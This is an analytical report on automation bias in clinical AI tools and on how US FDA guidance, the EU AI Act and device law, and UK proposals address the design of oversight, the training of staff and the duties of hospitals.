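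The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports on a survey which found that about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since then, as many more devices have come into use.

Hospitals that want to monitor their devices also lack detailed guidance from research. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, says researchers need to work out which measurements should trigger action, and how to measure over-reliance and deskilling alongside a device's accuracy. Accuracy can be hard to track because a confirmed diagnosis may arrive months later or not at all. A hospital can count overrides the same day, but must still decide how large a change should lead it to investigate the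 device, switch it off or retrain staff.

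## United States guidance on clinicians and algorithms

In the United States, the FDA considers automation bias mainly when deciding which software to regulate and what that software should tell its users. The agency regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so hospitals are largely responsible for training staff to manage the bias.

### Which decision support is a device

In December 2016, Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. Clinical decision support now falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

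| | To stay outside the definition, software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Marking a suspected nodule on a scan |
| 2 | Work from medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines | Suggesting a diagnosis from sources that nobody can verify |
| 3 | Support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
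| 4 | Let the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it | Predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |

Software that analyzes scans fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist could easily check its output. The mammography, chest X-ray and colonoscopy tools in earlier sections are therefore devices whether or not they cause automation bias. Automation bias affects legal status only for software that works from text and numbers, such as a patient's diagnosis and laboratory results.

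Even then, developers can struggle to tell whether their software is a device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a "pattern", so software that analyzes it fails the first criterion.

Software that is not a device can also use a device's output. The FDA counts both a radiologist's report and a summary of the marks that detection software has placed on a scan as medical information. If a radiologist accepts a wrong mark and includes it in the report, unregulated software may then recommend treatment based on that error.

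Software outside the definition of a device can also cause automation bias. The FDA's examples of software that may not count as a device include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, which are similar to the prescribing alerts that misled medical students in Lyell's experiment.

### What the FDA says about automation bias

The FDA discusses automation bias in one paragraph, under the fourth criterion. It defines the bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system" and describes errors of both commission and omission. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently. It says automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user does not have enough time to consider other information.

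The FDA cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M.L. Cummings for this. Later medical evidence supports it only in part. In Rosbach's experiment, time pressure made pathologists rely on the AI more, but did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. The FDA's rule does not depend entirely on the psychology, because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't stop to read a validation study, even if the urgency doesn't change how much they trust the software.

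The FDA therefore treats software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" as a device. Its examples include software that raises an alarm about a possible stroke or sepsis, and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. The commercial sepsis model that Sánchez describes would probably be a device on this reading, since it sent clinicians alerts.

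Whether software used in intensive care counts as a device depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of its recommendation, not on the setting alone. At an online meeting in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras, who works on digital health at the agency, said that the type of patient does not entirely determine whether software is a device. He added that some software could predict harm within 24 hours and still meet the fourth criterion.

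For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends giving the clinician four kinds of information, in the software or its labelling:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs about a patient, why they are relevant, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with enough about the data and clinical studies for the clinician to judge whether the results apply to their own patients
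- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most useful information first and making further detail available. None of this advice is compulsory, and a developer can choose another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis of the recommendation.

Deoras said that software built on a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review. Developers might try to enable this review with citations, but doctors in Chanda's study usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the chatbot's wrong one.

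So a developer can supply all the recommended information and still have users who accept wrong outputs. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, in which intended users try the product, to check whether it meets the fourth criterion. When asked at the March meeting what kind of testing would be suitable, Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations but might ask for test results if it doubted that a product met the criterion.

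### Two lists of treatments

Two of the FDA's examples show how much depends on the information a clinician receives. Both are programs that use a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies and give a doctor a prioritised list of treatments. One recommends cancer drugs and the other treatments for depression, and neither is for urgent decisions.

| Criterion | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
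|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met | Met |
| 2. Works from medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports the doctor's judgement | Met, because it offers a list of options | Met, for the same reason |
| 4. Doctor can review the basis | Met | Not met |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

The cancer program identifies the full reports of the studies behind its list of drugs and summarises how strong each study is. It explains the order of the list, points out the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from each drug's approved label. The depression program does not make the full reports available, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings.

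The developer of the depression program could apparently take it outside the definition by adding this material, without changing any of its recommendations. The program would then be easier to check, and a careful doctor might catch more of its errors. But a doctor who never opened the reports would be as exposed to a wrong recommendation as before, and the FDA would no longer oversee the program as a device.

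### How the guidance changed from 2022

The FDA issued the current version of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four statutory criteria did not change, but the FDA now interprets the third less strictly than it did in the 2022 version.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of automation bias | Under criterion 3, with a reference to criterion 4 | Under criterion 4 only |
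| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Software that gives one recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software that gives a risk score | A device | The same exception, where a single score is clinically appropriate |

The change to urgent decisions makes little practical difference, because software has to meet all four criteria and urgent uses still fail one. The exception for single recommendations matters more, because it would let a developer sell a program that suggests one antibiotic, based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, without first seeking FDA authorisation. The FDA calls this "enforcement discretion", meaning that the program is still legally a device but the agency chooses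 not to apply the requirements.

It is unclear how widely the exception will apply. A comment in the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate. Several antibiotics, for example, may suit the same infection. A developer who interprets this condition loosely could keep a product out of review until the FDA disagrees.

In 2022, the FDA treated single recommendations more strictly because of automation bias. It wrote that a user was "more likely to accept a single output as correct" than one from a list of options, and less likely to look for other information. The 2026 version omits this reasoning. FDA staff described the new exception in March without saying whether the agency still believed that single outputs carried more risk.

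The evidence that lists are safer is not strong. In Spitzer's study, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often after seeing a ranked list than after seeing a brief single answer. GPT-4 made too few errors for this to establish that lists are worse, but it is a reason not to assume that a list makes people think for themselves. The FDA may have had good reason to drop its earlier distinction, but that would not show that clinicians can safely use single-answer software that the agency has not reviewed.

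### What manufacturers of devices have to show

US rules already require medical devices to have labelling with adequate directions for use, and require manufacturers of many devices to check that the design meets users' needs under real or simulated conditions. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) proposes more detailed recommendations for AI. The agency published it as a draft in January 2025 and still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

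The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version of this guidance on the lower-priority "B-list", for documents that the FDA intends to publish "as resources permit". Until the FDA finalises the draft, manufacturers can use it as a sign of the agency's thinking, but it is marked "not for implementation". Final guidance on the human factors information that manufacturers should submit is also on the B-list.

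In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended users and "the level and type of training they are expected to have" or receive. It defines users broadly, to include technicians, people who install and maintain a device, and administrators who help decide how to deploy it. A manufacturer following the draft would therefore have to consider the hospital staff who oversee the device as well as the doctor using it.

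The FDA wants manufacturers to explain on the label what the output means, how automated the device is and where its training data came from. They should report accuracy with confidence intervals, break it down by patient group and disclose all known limitations. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor may need to know this when the device suggests that diagnosis. If safe use depends on the hospital monitoring the device, the label should explain how.

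The draft includes an invented label for software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The label warns that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. This is meant to prevent an error of omission, but a label warning may have little effect on a doctor who reads it once and then sees hundreds of negative results.

The advertised accuracy also depends on which cases the manufacturer counts. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as poor quality, including some that are just difficult to diagnose, and so appears more accurate. A clinician who relied on that accuracy figure would have too much confidence in the app. The FDA recommends checking how many cases the quality filter rejects and recalculating accuracy as if the device had got them all wrong.

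Human factors testing checks whether people can use the product safely. Under existing FDA guidance, as the draft describes it, manufacturers first identify "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. A manufacturer that finds any critical tasks should run a formal validation test with users. Otherwise, it may still test usability to show that it has controlled other risks, such as a clinician misreading a score.

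The FDA recognises that such misreadings are a particular problem with AI. It notes that users may be unable to verify a complex model's output, especially when they have little training in interpreting models or must act urgently. The draft suggests that manufacturers who rely on training to control a risk could include the training programme in their usability assessment. For more complex devices, it also suggests a small clinical study of how users interpret the outputs and what they do next.

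Either approach could measure automation bias, provided the users saw some wrong outputs. A test in which the device is always right can show that a radiologist understands what a coloured box means, but not whether they would reject a box in the wrong place. Adding a group of untrained users would also show whether the manufacturer's training helped.

The FDA also distinguishes the accuracy of a device alone from that of the "human-device team", an idea it takes partly from international principles on good machine learning practice. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which intended users read the same kind of cases with and without the device. The study measures whether they do at least as well with it as alone or with another device.

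This is a better test than measuring the algorithm's accuracy alone, but an overall result can hide automation bias. In the invented example of 100 scans, a manufacturer that submitted only the overall scores would have a successful study.

Reporting results separately for right and wrong outputs would reveal the problem, although there might be few wrong outputs to analyze. In a reader study of 200 typical cases with a device that is wrong 5% of the time, each reader would see only ten. Manufacturers could add more cases that the device gets wrong, as Taib's group did, and report them separately from the overall result. That would cost more, but hospitals would learn how their staff are likely to behave when the device fails.

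### Training in hospitals

Once a device is on the market, the FDA's requirements still apply mainly to its manufacturer. The manufacturer can state what training users need and may offer a course, but the hospital decides which staff attend and whether they are ready to use the device.

In its examples of software outside the definition, the FDA assumes that users are trained. In the cancer drug example, it writes that the doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the clinical studies behind the recommendations. A doctor in a busy clinic may not have that time. Even a doctor who is good at assessing clinical studies may have had no training in AI, and may still accept a wrong recommendation.

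In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, jointly published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. Its seven elements include local governance, continued monitoring of AI tools, and staff education and training. The guidance calls for both role-specific training and general AI literacy.

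The two organisations issued this as voluntary guidance, not as an accreditation standard. It is rightly aimed at hospitals, which can train their staff on the devices they use. But a hospital could run a course for every role and still not know whether its staff catch wrong outputs, as with the 20-hour course that the doctors in Qazi's study had completed.

### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

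Generative AI makes it harder to tell clinicians how far to trust a device. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft guidance nor a policy proposal. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the FDA paper contains 26 questions on subjects including risk, evaluation before and after a product reaches the market, and agentic AI (systems that can carry out a series of actions themselves).

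Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the FDA's suggested framework for assessing risk, which has two scales. One measures how strongly a product directs its user towards an action, up to taking the action itself. The other measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. A program that suggests several possible causes of a mild rash would be low on both scales, while one that adjusts a critically ill patient's medication would be high on both.

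The first scale resembles the 2022 concern about software that gives clinicians a single answer, but it is a matter of degree. The FDA could therefore ask for stronger evidence as a product becomes more directive, without having to sort every product into one of two categories. The two scales also separate how likely a clinician is to defer to a product from how much harm could follow. A product whose trivial suggestions clinicians readily accept needs less attention than one they occasionally defer to about a dangerous drug.

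Testing is another difficulty. The discussion paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* explains that manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. With generative AI, the range of both may be too large for this to be practical. If so, a clinician could learn little from a single accuracy figure on a label about how the product will answer a particular question, and training that relies on such figures to set expectations would be less useful.

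Many generative products will depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company may have built. One idea in the paper is for that company to give the FDA a file about the model to support reviews of devices built on it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The company seeking authorisation for a device would still have to show that the device was safe and effective.

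Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

That argument is persuasive for the model itself. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases and compare versions before releasing an update, whereas individual doctors may not notice when a model starts to fail, as in the heart-sound experiment.

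The case for holding developers responsible is weaker for errors that arise from how a hospital uses the product. The developer does not decide how many patients a doctor must see in an hour, or whether a junior doctor feels able to disagree with the software. It also cannot easily discover that staff have stopped reading the sources behind the answers unless the hospital shares its records. Who pays when a patient is harmed is a separate question for malpractice law. Even if developers had to answer for a device's performance, the hospital would still need to train its staff and check how they use the device.

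## The EU AI Act and medical device law

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires manufacturers of high-risk AI to help the people who oversee it stay aware of automation bias, and it gives hospitals duties of their own. Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028.

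The Medical Device Regulation, an older law, already binds manufacturers. EU lawmakers are considering moving the AI rules for devices into it. The move could remove hospitals' duties under those rules.

### Which devices are high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a "safety component" of one, and if that device needs a conformity assessment by a third party. In device law, the third party is a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have approved to check products before sale.

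Under EU medical device law, most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment needs a compliance check by an independent body. The AI Act classes AI devices that need this check as high-risk, including AI software that marks suspected cancers on mammograms. Devices in the lowest risk class usually do not need the check, because their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves.

The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a scanner's menus more convenient does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. The change has little effect on software that is itself a medical device.

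The Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients. The duties for these uses start earlier, on 2 December 2027. The amended text does not specify which date applies to a triage tool that is also a high-risk medical device.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that a tendency to cause automation bias is not a criterion for either route to high-risk classification. The Act addresses the bias only in systems already classified as high-risk.

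### Article 14: designing for oversight

Article 14 applies to the manufacturer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance
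- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

The clinician using the device can reject a single output, but noticing a gradual decline falls mainly to whoever oversees the device locally.

Article 14 allows the manufacturer to build safeguards into the device or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, and gives neither approach priority. For example, the manufacturer could hide the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, or tell the hospital to audit a sample of cases every month.

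Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that manufacturers will treat the awareness duty as a duty to give notice, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that notice is not enough because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that manufacturers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. Their reading is more useful, since trials suggest that awareness alone does not remove the bias. But the text requires only awareness, and the courts have not had to choose between the two readings because the duty does not yet apply.

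While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that people might trust AI over their own judgement and lose chances to develop their skills, and it called for safe design and appropriate training. The final Act does not include this fuller explanation of the problem.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names automation bias but not the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. They warn that manufacturers may therefore have an incentive to design systems that make overseers too sceptical. If a device is accurate, that scepticism could cause clinicians to make more errors than it prevents.

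### Articles 26 and 4: duties on hospitals

Article 26 applies to deployers, including hospitals, and the 2026 amendments did not change it. Its main requirement is that deployers assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Requiring authority addresses the worry in the MHRA's focus groups about junior staff who do not feel safe challenging the AI.

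The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the device. If the hospital has reason to think the device may be unsafe even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and stop using the device.

A hospital must keep an AI device's automatic logs for a period that suits the device's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, because a missed cancer may come to light a year later, when the hospital would no longer have the logs to check what the software had shown.

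Article 26 does not set a training syllabus or a number of hours, and it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that hospitals must still make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that they control its causes. Hospitals clearly control some of them. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied more on the AI under time pressure, and the hospital, not the manufacturer, decides how many cases a pathologist has to read in a day.

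It is also unclear how many people count as overseers. If a hospital assigned oversight to one lead radiologist, then under a narrow reading only that person would need to be competent and trained, although every radiologist using the device could accept a wrong output. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26, which could clarify this.

Article 4 sets a broader but weaker duty on AI literacy, which means the knowledge needed to use an AI system with awareness of its limits and risks. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025 to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, whatever the system's level of risk, so it also covers a general chatbot that a hospital gives its staff.

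Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The amended article adds that they do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the original wording already required only best efforts. But the original also set a "sufficient" level as the target, and the new wording sets no target.

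The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller businesses. This reason is less convincing for large hospitals, but the softer duty applies to them too.

A hospital must still take account of what its staff already know, how they will use the AI and which patients it will affect. Giving radiologists and receptionists the same short course would therefore be a weak way to comply. But a hospital could probably meet the duty without testing whether its radiologists reject wrong outputs.

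### One hospital, from 2025 to 2030

To see how the dates apply, suppose a public hospital in the EU bought software for reading mammograms in January 2026, when the product was already on the market.

| Date | What changes | Effect on this hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 starts to apply | It already has a literacy duty when it buys the software |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect | It must take measures to support literacy, with no guaranteed level |
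| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to devices | Neither applies to this software unless its design changes significantly |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | The manufacturer and the hospital must comply, if this deadline covers public hospitals |

In December 2026, the AI Act therefore requires this hospital to support its staff's AI literacy. It does not yet require the hospital to appoint a trained overseer for the mammography software, or the manufacturer to design the software with automation bias in mind. National law on healthcare and employment may add training duties.

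The duties for devices were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Union postponed them by a year because the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the rules were not ready.

Even in 2028, the duties will not cover every device in use. The exemption for older systems depends on when the manufacturer first sold that type and model, not on when a hospital bought it. A hospital could buy the same mammography software in 2029 and Articles 14 and 26 would still not apply, provided the design had not changed significantly.

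A private hospital using the same software might therefore never have to comply. Whether a public hospital must comply depends largely on whether it counts as a public authority, a term the Act does not define.

Manufacturers often retrain their models, and a large enough change would end the exemption. The hospital would depend on the manufacturer to tell it when this happened. The rule could also give manufacturers a reason to launch products before August 2028 and then delay major improvements.

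The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to hospitals, and it restricts significant decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's decision had depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions in this sense. If courts took the same approach to medicine, a clinic whose doctors almost always followed a device might be found to be making automated decisions, even if the doctors had the formal power to override it.

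### What device law already requires

The Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) has applied since May 2021, and a separate regulation covers laboratory tests. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account the device's ergonomics, where it will be used, and users' knowledge, experience and training.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks in a set order. They must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, user training. A manufacturer should not rely on training to deal with a risk that a better screen could remove. If users need special training or qualifications, the manufacturer must state this in the instructions.

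Manufacturers must keep collecting data after the device goes on sale, partly to find ways to make it easier to use. A use error caused by the device's ergonomics counts as an incident, even if nothing has broken.

These rules fit what is known about automation bias better than a duty of awareness does, because they start with the design. But the regulation never mentions the bias, and it is unclear whether a radiologist who accepts a wrong mark from the software has made a use error. A manufacturer could argue that the software performed within its stated error rate and that the radiologist judged poorly. The regulation also does not give hospitals a general duty to train staff who use devices.

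### The proposal to move AI rules into device law

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, the Act leaves most requirements to the product law. Medical device law is currently in Section A.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a wide revision of device law, COM(2025) 1023. An evaluation had found that the current rules caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI medical devices. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into Annex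 I of the device regulations.

The Parliament had already tried to incorporate the AI rules into product law through the omnibus. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed. Only machinery moved to Section B, and the device industry then focused on the revision of device law.

The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version of that revision that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its position on 8 December 2026, but the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomed some progress but warned of fewer independent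 checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members carry out such checks, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them.

If lawmakers moved devices to Section B on the same terms as machinery, the three duties would change as follows.

| Duty | Devices in Section A | Devices in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, oversight by design | Applies directly from 2 August 2028 | Applies only through matching rules in device law |
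| Article 26, competent overseers | Applies directly from 2 August 2028 | No longer applies, unless lawmakers put it elsewhere |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Applies now | On a literal reading, no longer applies to high-risk devices |

The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act would probably remain in some form. For machinery, the Commission must write rules that reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also carry over the Act's provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

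The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which explicitly requires a competent, trained overseer. The article also does not fit easily into Annex I of the device regulations, which covers how manufacturers design, make and label devices. Unless lawmakers write a separate duty for hospitals, the requirement could disappear before it applies to any device.

Most of the public argument has been about manufacturers. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer. It argues that device law already requires the manufacturer to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat the work without protecting patients further. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written against the Parliament's earlier attempt, objects that AI devices would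 keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it.

MedTech Europe's argument about duplicated paperwork is reasonable, and Health Action International's warning is overstated with regard to Article 14 if matching rules arrive on time. But a manufacturer's assessment under device law cannot replace the hospital's duty under Article 26 to choose and train overseers, so avoiding duplication is not a good reason to drop that article.

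The Commission could also limit how Article 14 applies to medical devices if they stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. Current device law does not mention a duty on automation bias, so the Commission would have trouble showing that the law fully matches Article 14 on this point.

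### Why the duty is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the law can require people to be aware of a bias, but it is hardly possible to check whether they are free of it. Awareness is a state of mind, but this alone does not make the duty unenforceable, since courts infer states of mind such as intent in criminal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that evidence of automation bias could show that a manufacturer or deployer had failed in its duty, though somebody would have to prove that the bias had occurred.

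One decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Of the cancers that the software missed in Taib's experiment, the median reader missed 29% alone and 61% with the software. If those rates held in a clinic, and everyone who would miss a cancer alone also missed it with the software, nearly half of the misses made with the software would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the software had caused the miss.

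An investigator could re-create the conditions and test the radiologist on many cases, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive. A standard psychological test might eventually be cheaper, but they note that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test for unconscious bias, predicts behaviour.

They think that, for now, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told about automation bias, for example, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. Such evidence is indirect, since a radiologist who accepts a normal result in a few seconds may be careless or may have an easy scan.

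Proving automation bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a manufacturer treats its system as fair if it selects women at at least 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the manufacturer's threshold. The employer may still consider the process fair, and the legal standard may differ from the manufacturer's.

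This objection is weaker in much of medicine, because a biopsy can usually show whether a marked spot was cancer. It still applies when no test can settle the diagnosis, or when doctors reasonably disagree about treatment.

### Testing designs and setting standards

Regulators can find out whether a device encourages automation bias without proving bias in an individual. They could require manufacturers to test for it before sale, in reader studies that include enough wrong outputs to report the results for those cases separately.

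Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement in this way could become the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Cost is a weaker objection for devices that interpret images, because their manufacturers often run reader studies anyway.

A good test result would not guarantee that a hospital's staff were free of automation bias, because people may behave differently after a year with an accurate device or at the end of a long shift. A regulator could still use the test to compare two screen designs and reject one that led users to make many more errors.

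Technical standards could make such tests routine. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards on human oversight to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that manufacturers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. They also suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

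A checklist would be cheaper than an experiment, but manufacturers might satisfy it with remedies that do not work. For instance, asking clinicians to judge a case before seeing the device's output has had mixed results in trials. A standard that specified how to test a design would be less likely to go out of date than one that specified which remedy to use.

A standard for hospitals could cover conditions that an inspector can check, such as who has the authority to switch the device off, how many cases each reader handles, and whether staff have practised on cases where the device is wrong. This would make "necessary competence" in Article 26 much less vague, although inspectors still could not establish what a radiologist was thinking.

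The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together. These standards could cover automation bias. If they leave it out, manufacturers will have to decide for themselves what Article 14 requires when it starts to apply to devices in August 2028.

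## Guidance in the United Kingdom and from international bodies

Great Britain has no counterpart to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act. No British rule specifically requires a manufacturer to design against automation bias, or a hospital to train its staff to manage it. The National Commission recommended changes in September 2026 and the government accepted them, but the changes will take years to carry out. Until then, manufacturers can follow voluntary principles from regulators and international bodies.

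### What British rules require now

The main device law in Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, is based on an older EU directive. Like current EU device law, it requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' training. It does not settle whether accepting a device's wrong output is a use error.

The MHRA's guidance on human factors and usability, first published in 2017, explains how a manufacturer can meet these requirements. The manufacturer describes the users, the setting and the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm. It then tries early designs on users, fixes the problems they run into, and tests the finished product on people like those who will use it. The guidance is not law, and because it covers devices of every kind, it has no specific advice for makers of AI devices to include wrong outputs in the final test.

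Sometimes nobody outside the company checks this work before the product goes on sale. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission found that many AI devices are "self-declared as Class I", the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. It thinks some may need more oversight before hospitals use them.

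Some AI products fall outside medical device law. Under recent MHRA guidance reported by HTN, these include ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and writes it up, if the software only transcribes or summarises the conversation, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. A tired doctor can still approve a fluent summary that leaves out an allergy. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, has begun investigating the use of this technology in hospitals.

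### What the National Commission recommended

Two practising NHS doctors, Alastair Denniston and Henrietta Hughes, led the Commission, which published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Commission is an advisory body and cannot make rules.

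HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) describes a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors in the development, design and testing of software and AI devices. This could fill the gap in the 2017 guidance, provided the MHRA asks for tests in which the device is sometimes wrong.

The Commission also wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility, each with distinct duties. When a manufacturer sells to a healthcare provider, their contract should set out the risk controls that each side will maintain. The Commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

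For mammography software, such a contract might require the manufacturer to report missed cancers every three months and announce updates in advance. The hospital might agree to limit how many scans each radiologist reads in a session and to train new staff before they use the software. But a contract helps only if its terms are good, and a small clinic may have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

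Contracts also do not settle who pays when a patient is harmed. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. It was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. Medical Protection's members would benefit from such a change, but the criticism is fair, because a doctor may still have to defend a decision that the software influenced even when the hospital and manufacturer have agreed on every risk control.

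The Commission proposes that the Department of Health and Social Care and the UK's other health departments develop an AI readiness toolkit for hospitals. Hospitals would use it to judge whether they are ready to deploy a particular product, what risk controls they need and who should be in charge. They would share their methods and, in return, get access to a collection of other hospitals' methods.

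A toolkit for a specific product could be much more useful than a general checklist. For example, it could list the cancers the software tends to miss and include practice cases for radiologists. But hospitals would assess themselves. Many already appear to skip the safety assessments that NHS standards call for, so a voluntary toolkit might go unused in the hospitals that most need it.

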